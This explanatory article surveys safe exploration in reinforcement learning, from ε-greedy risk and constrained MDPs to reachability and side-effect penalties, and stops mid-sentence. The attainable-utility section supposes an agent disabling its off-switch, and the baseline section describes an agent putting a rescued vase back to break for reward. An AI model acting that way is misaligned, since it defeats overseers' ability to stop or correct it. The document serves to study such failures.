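# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: mathematical definitions of safety and safety learned from people

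## What safe exploration asks of a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, without being shown the right answers. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns higher scores. The approach suits tasks where the goal is easy to state but the way to reach it is hard to write down. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) uses chess as its example.

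Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error without doing serious harm. A system that learns by trying things will sometimes try bad ones. A bad action in a video game loses a few points, but one by a robot helicopter can make it crash.

The learning system is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each time step, the agent observes the current state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. The rule may involve chance, such as turning left with probability 0.7 in a given state. The standard mathematical model of this interaction is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Those probabilities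 don't depend on how the agent reached the current state, and the agent doesn't know them at the outset.

The agent tries to maximise its expected return, the average over many runs of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Experience usually comes in episodes, which are single attempts that begin in a starting state and end with a reset. A simulator can be reset automatically, but someone has to retrieve a robot that has fallen down a stairwell.

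An agent that always took the action it currently rates highest would never learn about the others. So it explores, taking some actions to learn about them. In the simplest scheme, called ε-greedy, the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one it rates highest.

### A robot beside a ledge

Suppose a robot walks along a path beside a ledge. It has four actions (forward, back, left, right), and left takes it over the edge. Let ε be 0.1, so that the robot acts at random one time in ten. Even if all its non-random actions are safe, the chance of a fall at each step is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. The chance of getting through 100 steps without a fall is then 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%, so the robot has about a 92% chance of going over the edge.

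Lowering ε does not help much, because the random actions that put the robot at risk are also the ones it learns from. At ε = 0.01 the chance of a fall over 100 steps drops to about 22%, but the robot now needs roughly 1,000 steps to make as many exploratory moves as it made before in 100, and over 1,000 steps the chance of a fall is back at 92%.

Increasing the penalty for a fall does not help either. Whether the designer sets the reward for falling at −100 or at minus a million, the robot behaves exactly the same before its first fall, because it learns the reward only by receiving it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) makes the general point that random exploration has to visit an undesirable state before the agent can label it undesirable, so in a high-risk environment no agent can avoid such states altogether without some knowledge from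 outside its own experience. This limit seems to apply to any algorithm, since past rewards give no information about a reward the agent has never received unless somebody has built in an assumption about how states resemble one another.

A heavy penalty after the first fall can make the agent too cautious. The robot by the ledge, for example, may learn to stand still. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, observe that large early penalties can trap an agent in a mediocre policy and deter it from risky regions where the rewards are high. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating safety as one more term in the reward, because a violation may be rare but catastrophic, unacceptable even in training, or impossible to capture with a smooth penalty.

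The course reading *RL q learning* includes a version of the ledge, the standard "cliff walking" exercise, in which the agent loses one point for each move and 100 for stepping off the cliff, and ε is again 0.1. Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the return of each action, learns a route right along the edge, which is the best route for an agent that has stopped exploring. The agent in the exercise is still exploring, so it sometimes falls off. The exercise then returns it to the start, a reset that has no counterpart outside a simulator.

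### Three separate demands

The cliff-walking agent found a good route but fell repeatedly while learning it. Whether it learned safely depends on the goal, which could be a safe final policy, safety throughout training, or safety in places the agent has never seen. People often confuse these goals, but a method can achieve one without the others.

Many methods aim to make the final policy safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) includes an experiment that tracks the total number of safety violations during training with SAC, a widely used learning algorithm. The total levels off, so the policy learns to avoid violations, but only after the agent has committed many. Even the common methods that maximise reward under a limit on expected cost generally do not guarantee that the limit holds during learning, according to *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement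 Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and aerial robots. Violations during training may be acceptable if the agent trains only in a simulator.

Safe exploration requires an agent to stay safe throughout training. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, state this requirement for a series of episodes. They tolerate poor performance in early episodes and add up the shortfall, but the safety limit must hold in every episode, and doing better later does not make up for a violation. Few methods offer this. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recorded whether each algorithm had a safety guarantee during training, after training, or not at all. Among the algorithms they list that learn by acting and use the popular limit on expected total cost, only DOPE has a guarantee during training.

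A simple way to make training safe is to keep the agent from acting in the world. As Wachi and colleagues point out, an agent that learns only from recorded data cannot hurt anyone while it learns. Its policy may still be unsafe once deployed.

A learning agent also needs to stay safe in situations it did not train on. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of eight common safe reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated diabetes patients. The policies kept clinical risk low on the patients used for training, but on new patients they frequently performed worse and violated the safety margins. They had met the algorithms' safety limits in training, but the new patients' bodies responded differently.

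### Harm, period and probability

A definition of "safe throughout training" has to specify what counts as harm, over what period, and how probable it is allowed to be. For the robot, harm might mean any fall, only a fall that breaks something, or coming within half a metre of the edge.

How strict a risk limit is depends on the period it covers. A 1% limit on the chance of falling at each step allows a 63% chance of at least one fall over 100 steps. Keeping the risk to 1% over all 100 steps requires a risk of about one in 10,000 at each step. Even then, at least one fall is almost certain if training lasts for 1,000 such episodes.

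When outcomes are random, a definition of safety must also specify whether it limits the average cost or the cost of every episode. Suppose one robot scrapes a wall in every episode, at a cost of 1, while another does no damage in 99 episodes out of 100 and causes damage with a cost of 100 in the remaining one. Both have an average cost of 1, so a limit on the average treats them the same. A rule that no episode may cost more than 5 accepts the first robot and rejects the second.

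Wachi and colleagues set out seven common ways of writing the safety requirement. All seven fit the template "maximise expected return subject to f(π) ≤ 0", where π is the policy, but they define f differently. Some count visits to a list of unsafe states and others add up a numerical cost, either over a whole episode or at each step. Some limit an average, one caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and the strictest require the limit to hold with probability 1. An agent under the stricter rules usually earns less reward.

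Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, instead sort safety requirements by strength. At the strongest level, the system is certain to satisfy the constraint at every step. At the next level, it satisfies the constraint with a stated probability. At the weakest, it is only encouraged to satisfy the constraint, for instance by a penalty. They place limits on the expected total cost of a run at this weakest level. Wachi and colleagues describe this kind of limit as one of the most popular in the field, so a reader who sees "safe reinforcement learning" on a paper should check which level of safety the method provides.

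### How researchers framed the problem in 2015 and 2016

The survey by García and Fernández is one of two texts from the mid-2010s that still shape the discussion. It defined safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" means the definition covers work on both training and the final policy. This breadth was useful for a survey, but it has since caused some confusion.

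The survey divides the methods into two groups. One group changes what the agent optimises. In an example the survey takes from the researcher Matthias Heger, the agent chooses between two policies. Leaving aside a small term common to both, one policy earns 311 on average but can earn as little as 44, and the other earns 310 every time. An agent that maximises expected return chooses the first policy, while an agent that maximises its worst case chooses the second. Other methods in this group subtract a measure of risk from the return or impose limits, as in a constrained MDP, where the agent maximises reward while keeping one or more costs within bounds. Methods in this group can make an agent too cautious. In one test the survey cites, a worst-case learner in a cliff world turned out to be extremely pessimistic.

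The other group keeps the objective the same and changes how the agent explores. A teacher may give the agent initial knowledge, demonstrations, or advice during learning, or the agent may use a measure of risk to choose exploratory actions. The groups overlap, as García and Fernández acknowledge, because changing an agent's objective also changes how it explores. But their argument about labelling bad states supports using outside knowledge, since a worst-case learner that starts with no information about the ledge still has to discover the worst case.

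A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed safe exploration among five practical problems of accidents in machine learning. It defined the problem as ensuring that exploratory actions do not have "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". In the paper's running example, an office cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The word "outweigh" implies that enough learning could justify some harm. Wendl and colleagues require the limit to hold in every episode, which rules out trading harm for learning, except for any trade already made by whoever sets the limit.

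Amodei and colleagues noted that ε-greedy and similar schemes make no attempt to avoid danger. More sophisticated exploration might be worse, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan can do more damage than one that acts at random. But even a little prior knowledge can help an agent avoid danger. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know very little about tigers to see that the book is safer.

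"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes that engineers often hard-code ways to avoid known dangers. For example, a helicopter's software can override the learned policy and climb whenever the machine gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. The paper suggests that it may be impossible to list every failure in advance for an agent that runs a power grid. It outlines six more general approaches. One is to change the objective so that it gives weight to rare disasters. The others are to learn from demonstrations, explore in simulation, keep the agent inside a region where even the worst action is recoverable, allow only actions from which a trusted policy could recover, and have a person check risky actions.

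In 2016, the risk-sensitive objectives had not yet been tried with deep neural networks, but Wendl and colleagues cite eleven papers from 2018 to 2024 that apply deep reinforcement learning to safe learning. They report that methods with proofs of safety still often struggle with complex tasks, while methods that can handle such tasks typically fail to keep the agent safe as it learns.

The 2016 paper also placed safe exploration among the problems that arise when the designer has the right objective but the agent knows too little. This assumes that someone has already defined harm. The main approaches to safe exploration differ in who defines "safe" and in what form. If "safe" means that the agent can always get back from wherever it goes, the definition comes largely from the structure of the environment. In other approaches, the designer writes down limits in advance. Some require a proof,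 built on the designer's limits and assumptions, that must cover an action before the agent may take it. In others, people judge what the agent does, or proposes to do, as it learns.

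## Safety as the ability to return

An agent that can always get back to where it started can still do everything it could do at the beginning, even if it has wasted time and collected poor rewards. If each step earns between 0 and 1 point, a detour of 50 steps, including the return, loses at most 50 points. A trap is a state, or group of states, from which the agent can never get back to where it could do well, so an agent that falls into one can lose points at every step from then on.

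Defining safety as the ability to return lets a designer avoid listing harms. The robot by the ledge should stay on the path because it could not climb back up, so nobody has to add ledges to a list of dangers. The definition also helps when the designer has written the wrong reward. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out in *Conservative Agency* that designers can correct a reward function after they see an agent misbehave, but this is futile if the agent has already destroyed what it would need to do the right thing.

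An environment is ergodic if an agent can reach every state from every other, so that it can undo any mistake. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) observes that almost all exploration methods assume ergodicity, and that researchers present the assumption as a harmless technicality. The assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot recover on its own from a crash. *Safe Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis proposal from 2016, makes the same point about field robotics, where nobody can simply replace an expensive robot after a "deadly" action. Many exploration algorithms favour states the agent has rarely visited, which in a non-ergodic environment can lead it into states from which it cannot return.

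### The chance of getting home

Moldovan and Abbeel drop the assumption and instead put a requirement on the agent's policy. The user chooses a safety level δ, such as 0.98. Roughly, a policy is δ-safe if someone could interrupt the agent at an unplanned moment, order it home, and expect it to arrive with probability at least δ. They don't require certainty because in most environments a very unlucky run of events could break the system.

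Formally, an exploring policy πₒ is δ-safe if there is a policy πᵣ such that

E_β E_{s₀,πₒ} ( E_{S_T,πᵣ} (B) ) ≥ δ

Each E is an average. The agent's belief β is a probability distribution over the environments the agent might be in. For example, it might give probability 0.5 to an environment where the agent can climb a certain slope and 0.5 to one where it cannot. The home state is s₀, and the agent follows the outbound policy πₒ while it explores. The order to come home arrives at the recall time T, when the agent is in state S_T. From there the agent follows the return policy πᵣ. B is 1 if the agent gets home and 0 if it never does, so the average of B is the probability of getting home.

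The innermost average covers chance events on the way back. The middle one covers chance events on the way out, including the recall time, and the outer one covers the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. Moldovan and Abbeel have the recall come with probability 1 − γ at each step, so with γ = 0.99 it comes after about 100 steps on average. The recall time can also be fixed in advance.

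### Three simpler definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that only policies can be safe or unsafe, although it would be easier to label individual states or actions as safe and keep the agent to those. Suppose an agent explores by crossing an icy bridge, each crossing carries a 10% risk of permanent loss, and nothing else on the trip is dangerous. The agent has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 chance of still being able to return after two crossings, and a 0.729 chance after three. At a safety level of 0.8, a policy that crosses twice is safe and one that crosses three times is not. A single label for the crossing would either allow the policy with three crossings or rule out the policy with two. In Moldovan and Abbeel's own example, two policies start with the same action in the same state, but one meets a level of 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a trap.

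The formula uses one return policy, πᵣ, for the whole belief, rather than a separate policy for each environment the agent might be in. For example, a one-way door might lead into a room with two exits. In half of the possible environments the left exit leads home and the right one drops into a pit, and in the other half the exits are swapped. A definition that required only that some way home exist in each environment would rate the trip as perfectly safe, but the agent doesn't know which exit to take, and any single return policy works in only half of the environments. The formula errs towards caution, since πᵣ depends only on the current state, and a real agent could also use what it noticed on the way home.

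The third shortcut replaces the belief with a single environment that has the average transition probabilities. This treats uncertainty about a fixed fact as randomness that is redrawn at every step. Suppose the only way back is through a gate that is either permanently open or permanently locked, with probability 0.5 each. In the average environment, each push has a 0.5 chance of opening the gate, so the agent gets through within ten pushes with probability above 99.9%. The actual chance of getting back is 0.5, because pushing a locked gate again does not open it.

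### A bound that a computer can check

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that, under the correct definition of safety, deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. They translate 3SAT, a standard hard problem, into a question about whether an agent can get home. 3SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". In the environment they build, the way home is open only if the actual assignment satisfies every clause. The agent doesn't know this assignment and considers all of them equally likely. It therefore has some chance of getting home exactly when the clauses have a solution, so a fast test for whether a safe policy exists would also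 solve 3SAT quickly.

Moldovan and Abbeel therefore compute a lower bound on the probability of return. They go back to the average environment but charge the agent for every action whose outcome probabilities it is unsure of. The charge is

σ(s,a) = Σ E_β ( min(0, P − p) )

where P is the probability of moving to a given next state in one possible environment, p is its average over the belief, and the sum runs over all next states. The charge is zero where the agent knows the probabilities and negative where it does not. For a move that either always works or always fails, it comes to −2p(1 − p), with p now the believed chance that the move works.

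At the gate, the penalty is −0.5 for each push. Let v be the value of standing behind the gate, with getting home counted as 1. Then v = −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5v, which gives v = 0. The true chance of getting home is 0.5, so the bound is valid but pessimistic. Moldovan and Abbeel report that the penalty is twice as large as necessary in their grid worlds. Halving it in the gate example gives exactly 0.5.

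The algorithm first finds the return policy with the best lower bound from every state, which is an ordinary MDP problem. It then finds the outbound policy that explores best while keeping the overall bound at δ or above, which is a constrained MDP problem. The agent takes one action, updates its belief with what it observes, and plans again. Any policy that meets this bound is δ-safe under the belief, though the algorithm may reject some other δ-safe policies.

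The formula defines safety under the agent's belief, so if that belief gives almost no weight to the real environment, the agent can satisfy the formula and still be unable to return. The agent also needs to learn about places before it goes there, so the belief usually has to link what the agent sees in one state to what it expects in another. Instead of writing a list of harms, the designer has to supply a fairly good account of how the world might work.

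### Grid worlds and a simulated Mars

The first experiment uses a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The agent can always step down but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares next to it. In one example, a move east is safe with probability 0.8, because only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the way back. When the safety level δ is 1, the agent does not go east, even though there is more to discover there. It does go when δ is low enough, although the bound overestimates the chance of failure as 0.4 instead of 0.2.

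In randomly generated grids, agents with the safety constraint uncovered a larger share of the squares than agents without it. The unconstrained agents tended to fall into a hole early and stay there for the rest of the run.

The second experiment simulates a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into squares 20 metres across. The rover may move only on slopes between 45 degrees down and 5 degrees up. Its initial belief about the terrain comes from satellite height data, which its sensors refine as it drives. Moldovan and Abbeel measured exploration by how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain (the entropy of its height map) in 15,000 steps.

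| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.62 s |

The unconstrained rover promptly got stuck in a crater. A rover that used average transition probabilities did as badly, even with its safety level, δ, set at 0.98, so the problem shown by the third counter-example matters in practice. No exploration was possible at δ = 1. Lowering δ from 0.98 to 0.70 let the rover learn nearly five times as much, but 0.70 allows a 30% chance of losing the rover, which few space agencies would accept.

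These results are good evidence that an explorer in a world full of traps learns more if it keeps a way back, but they come from simulations in which a state is little more than a position on a map and one rule about slopes governs every move. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) also describes the earlier method as computationally demanding even for small state spaces, because it solves a large linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints) at every step. Its own method keeps the idea of ergodicity but starts from a set of states already known to be safe.

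### Learning to undo

Robots with cameras and many joints have far too many states for this kind of planning. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) instead trains two policies at the same time. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy earns reward for bringing the agent back to states like those it started in. For example, a walking robot's reset policy gets a high reward when the robot is standing upright.

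The reset policy also checks the forward policy's actions. Before the agent takes an action, it looks up the reset policy's Q-value for that action, which estimates how much reset reward the agent could still earn afterwards. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, the Q-value estimates the probability of a successful reset. When the value is below a threshold, the agent does not take the action and the reset policy takes over, which Eysenbach and colleagues call an early abort. If the reset policy fails several episodes in a row, a person performs a "hard reset".

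In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without increasing the steps needed to solve the task. In a simulated task where an arm pushes a puck, the agent learned somewhat more slowly than one that started over after every episode, but it eventually matched that agent's reward with half the hard resets. A simulated cheetah running near a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets and earned a much higher reward, apparently because it spent less of its training stranded at the bottom.

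Eysenbach and colleagues do not prove a limit on failures. The reset policy learns from experience, and early in training it can miss a dangerous state. To reduce this risk, they train several Q-functions with different random initializations. A cautious agent aborts if any Q-function gives a value below the threshold.

A threshold on single actions also has the problem of the icy bridge. Each crossing leaves a 0.9 chance of return, so an agent with a threshold of 0.8 would approve every one. After 20 crossings, its chance of having survived would be about 12%. The experiments support a less laborious way to train robots when a person is available to rescue them. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues aim for agents that ask for help only when they need it, for example after an arm has pushed an object off the table, so that nobody has to watch all the time.

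### Measuring lost options

Requiring a return to the starting state treats all irreversible acts alike. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out that a robot crossing a room can go around a vase, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. A strict rule against irreversible change forbids breaking either the vase or the eggs. They replace the rule with a penalty, so that the agent receives its task reward minus w × d, where d measures the damage to its options and w is a weight. The agent can then break eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough, but it won't break the vase to save a few seconds.

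A penalty for making the starting state unreachable would not be enough. It takes its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking another ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

Here |S| is the number of states, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can reach state x from its current state s, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with a baseline state s′.

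If the state records only whether each of three vases is whole or broken, there are eight possible states, all reachable at the start. Breaking one vase makes half of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two gives a penalty of 0.75, and breaking three gives 0.875. The penalty grows with the damage, but the first vase adds more to it than the other two together, and with a hundred vases the first would still add more than the other ninety-nine. With each vase it breaks, the agent has less reason to be careful with the rest.

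The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a toy environment where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent penalised for lost reachability takes the dish off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. Comparing with what would have happened if the agent had never acted avoids this but creates another problem. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. The best results came from comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, and following the effects of both forward in time.

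Turner and colleagues generalise from reaching states to pursuing goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂, … and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s,a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅) |

Qᵢ(s,a) is the return the agent would get under Rᵢ if it took action a and then acted optimally, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent maximises its task reward minus λ times the penalty, which is scaled so that the size of the auxiliary rewards does not matter. The penalty counts increases in Qᵢ as well as decreases. Otherwise an agent could disable its off-switch without penalty, since staying on increases the return it could get under almost every goal.

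The auxiliary rewards can be random. In one grid world, five random reward functions were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to pursue one goal tends to go with the ability to pursue others, including the correct one the designer failed to write down. Their full method passed all five of their grid-world tests. Relative reachability in its original form failed two, but they expected it to pass if it used their baseline and penalised increases as well as decreases. Krakovna and colleagues later tested both measures with the step-by-step baseline in three environments of their own, and both did well.

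Neither set of experiments shows safe exploration. The agents that learned by trial and error began by acting at random, for 4,000 episodes in one paper and with gradually declining randomness over 9,000 episodes in the other, and the researchers scored the agents' final behavior. Turner and colleagues say they are concerned with the final policy. To use such a penalty from the first step, an agent would already need a model of its actions' consequences, and Turner and colleagues gave their planning agents a perfect one.

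The weight λ must also be set. With λ above 1, the agent in Turner and colleagues' tests never finished its task, because ending the episode gave up every auxiliary goal at once. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system runs, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that set thresholds from observed data. It also replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions. The method guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. However, someone must still specify which outcomes are undesirable, and a limit on the long-run rate gives little protection against a single irreversible outcome.

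### Good acts that cannot be undone

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the focus on ergodicity flawed, though they accept that it can be a good rule of thumb in some robotics problems. Requiring ergodicity rules out good irreversible actions, such as removing a tumour, along with bad ones, and in many applications ergodicity has no bearing on safety.

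One reply is to choose carefully what the state includes. Driving on Mars leaves tracks and wears out the wheels, but the simulation's state includes neither, so the rover can "return" to a square. A designer could also include vases in the state and leave out eggs, so that breaking a vase would prevent a return but breaking an egg would not. This works only because the designer has already decided that vases matter and eggs do not, and the definition seemed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

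Krakovna and colleagues respond by using a penalty, which lets a valuable act go ahead despite its permanent effects. Ray and colleagues object to penalties in general because a designer who knows how safe the agent should be still cannot work out the right weight before training. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted, which nobody has outside a test. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a heavy penalty and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. This seems better, though it assumes that the agent becomes useful before it becomes harmful.

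The definition can also be too permissive. A delivery robot that knocks over a pedestrian and drives home meets Moldovan and Abbeel's condition if the state records only the robot's location. Adding the pedestrian to the state helps with permanent injuries but not with a broken leg that heals in six weeks, because the robot can still return to the original state and the calculation leaves out the pain. Krakovna and colleagues' measure can be set to penalize delay, but the penalty would be the same for any equally long delay in reaching the same number of states, whether or not anyone was hurt. Turner and colleagues included a person in one of their tests, and their agent learned to walk around him. Bumping into him removed him from the grid permanently, however, so the test provides little evidence about harm that heals.

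Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value and learning those weights from human feedback. The measure could then distinguish a hurt pedestrian from a closed door, but it would still require asking people what counts as harm. Ray and colleagues propose that the designer state the safety requirements explicitly, as costs separate from the reward.

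## Safety as limits written by the designer

The simplest safety specification is a limit that the system must never cross. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) set such a limit for a simulated gas turbine in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. More fuel gives the turbine more power but also makes the combustion chamber hum, and heavy humming can damage the machine. The reward at each step rises with the power and falls with the humming. The designer picks a threshold τ, and any transition (a move from one state to the next) with a reward below τ counts as fatal.

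The other labels follow from this one. A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that the agent will avoid a fatal transition from there. A state is critical if the agent can still avoid one, but at least one of its actions might be fatal or lead to a supercritical state. All remaining states are safe. A safe policy takes the agent from any critical state back to a safe one in a finite number of steps, without a fatal transition.

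Supercritical states, from which damage is already certain, need their own label because they can look harmless, and a designer who listed only the damaging states would miss them. In the simulation, fuel runs from 0 to 1 and changes by at most 0.05 per step, and each step multiplies the humming by about twice the fuel level. At a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming of 4, the reward is about 2.7, far above the threshold of −1. But even if the controller then cuts the fuel by the full 0.05 at every step, the humming climbs to 6.8 and then to 10.9, and the reward drops to about −2.

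Hans and colleagues accept that a designer can hardly specify in advance how safe each action is, so their agent estimates this from experience. It measures an action's safety as the lowest reward it would receive if it took the action and then followed a backup policy, such as the plant's existing controller. The agent explores outwards from the starting state, one level at a time, and tries only actions it estimates to be safe. In two simulated runs, it caused no fatal transitions and collected enough data to compute an optimal policy. However, the simulation had only two variables and no randomness, while a real plant has many variables and a lot of randomness.

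The designer sets one threshold, and the reward determines which states count as unsafe, although Ray and colleagues cite this work as an example of people labelling states "safe" and "unsafe". This is convenient, but it means that good performance can offset damage. Under the simulation's formula, a humming of 8 is fatal at a fuel level of 0.2 but acceptable at 0.95, because the extra power raises the reward. If humming that heavy cracks the chamber, it presumably does so however much electricity the turbine is producing.

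### Costs kept apart from the reward

A constrained MDP avoids this by recording harm separately. It is an ordinary MDP with additional cost functions C₁, …, Cₘ, each of which attaches a number to every transition, and a limit dᵢ for each cost. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the expected cost of a policy π in the same way as its expected return:

J_Cᵢ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

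The feasible policies are those that keep every cost within its limit:

Π_C = { π : J_Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i }

The agent must find the policy in Π_C with the highest expected return J(π), so a policy that breaks any limit is ruled out however much reward it earns. For the robot by the ledge, C₁ might be 1 for every step within half a metre of the edge and C₂ might be 1 for a fall. The designer could then set a generous limit on C₁ and a very small one on C₂.

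If costs are discounted with a factor of γ = 0.99, a fall at step 500 counts for less than 1% of a fall at the start. Many experiments therefore add up costs without discounting, although it makes sense to discount distant rewards.

When the environment is small and the designer knows all the transition probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy that satisfies the limits. A learning agent doesn't know those probabilities, so it has to look for a policy without them. The definition specifies which policies are acceptable in the end, but Ray and colleagues acknowledge that it does not by itself specify how the agent can stay within the limits during that search.

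### The case for limits over penalties

Ray and colleagues nevertheless proposed in 2019 making constrained reinforcement learning the field's standard way of stating the problem. Their main argument is that penalties are hard to choose in advance. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied their paper, illustrates this difficulty with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision.

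Suppose a car earns 10 for each trip and is fined for each collision. Reckless driving completes 12 trips a day with one collision, and careful driving completes 8 trips a day with one collision every ten days. Careful driving earns more only if the fine is above about 44. If reckless driving allowed 15 trips a day, the fine would have to be above about 78. The designer can't know these figures in advance because they depend on what the car will learn to do. But the designer can set a limit from the start of one collision every ten days, the most anyone will accept, and let the algorithm adjust the fine until the car meets it.

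A fixed penalty also places no requirement on the agent's behaviour during training, even if it leads to a safe policy in the end. A limit has the same problem unless the algorithm can enforce it from the first episode. Ray and colleagues say constraints solve the problem when combined with exploration that satisfies them, but such exploration is hard to achieve.

Their argument from engineering practice is stronger. Safety engineers, including those who write NASA's standards, identify hazards and keep the system away from them. Safety requirements usually have a point beyond which more caution isn't useful, and the limit d marks that point. A penalty has no such point, so it keeps rewarding the agent for unnecessary caution.

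Ray and colleagues also expect prohibitions to carry over between tasks better than goals do. A reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another, but a cost for striking a person applies to both tasks. They offer this as a conjecture and did not test it. It seems right for a rule against striking people, but less so for a rule such as "keep the blade away from soft material", which suits a packing robot but would make a surgical robot useless.

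### Seven ways to write a limit

A limit on expected total cost is only one possibility. The seven formulations that Wachi and colleagues collected fall into three groups. In the table, c is the cost and s is the state at step h. The limit is ξ, or ξₕ if it can change from step to step.

| Group | What it limits | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | Total cost | E[Σ γʰ cₕ] ≤ ξ |
| Expected | Visits to unsafe states | E[Σ γʰ 1(sₕ unsafe)] ≤ ξ |
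| Expected | Cost at each step | E[cₕ] ≤ ξₕ for every h |
| Chance | Ever entering an unsafe state | P(some sₕ is unsafe) ≤ ξ |
| Almost sure | Total cost | P(Σ γʰ cₕ ≤ ξ) = 1 |
| Almost sure | Cost at each step, fixed limit | P(cₕ ≤ ξ) = 1 for every h |
| Almost sure | Cost at each step, varying limit | P(cₕ ≤ ξₕ) = 1 for every h |

The type of limit can reverse which of two policies counts as safe. Take again the robot that scrapes a wall in every episode at a cost of 1 (policy A) and the one that does damage costing 100 in one episode out of 100 (policy B). Both satisfy an expected limit of 1, but only A satisfies an almost-sure limit of 1. If the designer instead allows at most a 5% chance of any harm in an episode, only B passes, because A does some harm every time. This chance limit is more than a relaxed almost-sure limit, because it ignores how bad the harm is. That is reasonable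 if all the harms are about equally serious, but dangerous if one is a scratch and another is a death.

Wachi and colleagues show that some of these formulations are special cases of others. A limit on visits to unsafe states becomes a limit on total cost if each visit costs 1. A limit on total cost becomes a limit on each step if the agent tracks its remaining budget. Leaving discounting aside, if the limit is 5 and the cost so far is 2, the next step may cost at most 3, and the total stays within 5 exactly when no step costs more than the remaining budget. The same method works for both expected and almost-sure limits. The step-by-step versions with varying limits are therefore the most general in their groups. For the almost-sure version, the agent must include the remaining budget in its state, since an action that was acceptable early in the episode may be forbidden later.

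The chance limit has no exact equivalent among the others, but a designer can replace it with a stricter limit on the expected number of steps spent in an unsafe state. The probability of entering an unsafe state at least once is never greater than this expected number, so limiting the number to 0.05 guarantees a chance of at most 5%. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation, and it can be very conservative. If policy B's cost of 100 comes from 100 steps in an unsafe state, its chance of harm is only 1%, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 1, twenty times the limit. To pass, B would have to enter the unsafe state in no more than one episode in 2,000.

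In practice, the choice of limit often depends on what software exists. Wachi and colleagues note that the well-maintained code libraries mostly implement limits on total cost, either expected or almost sure. They consider step-by-step limits easier to handle, and most algorithms with proofs of safety during training use them.

### A price that the algorithm adjusts

The usual way to train an agent under a limit on expected cost is the Lagrangian method, which takes its name from a general technique for optimisation under constraints. It turns the constrained problem into a contest over one expression:

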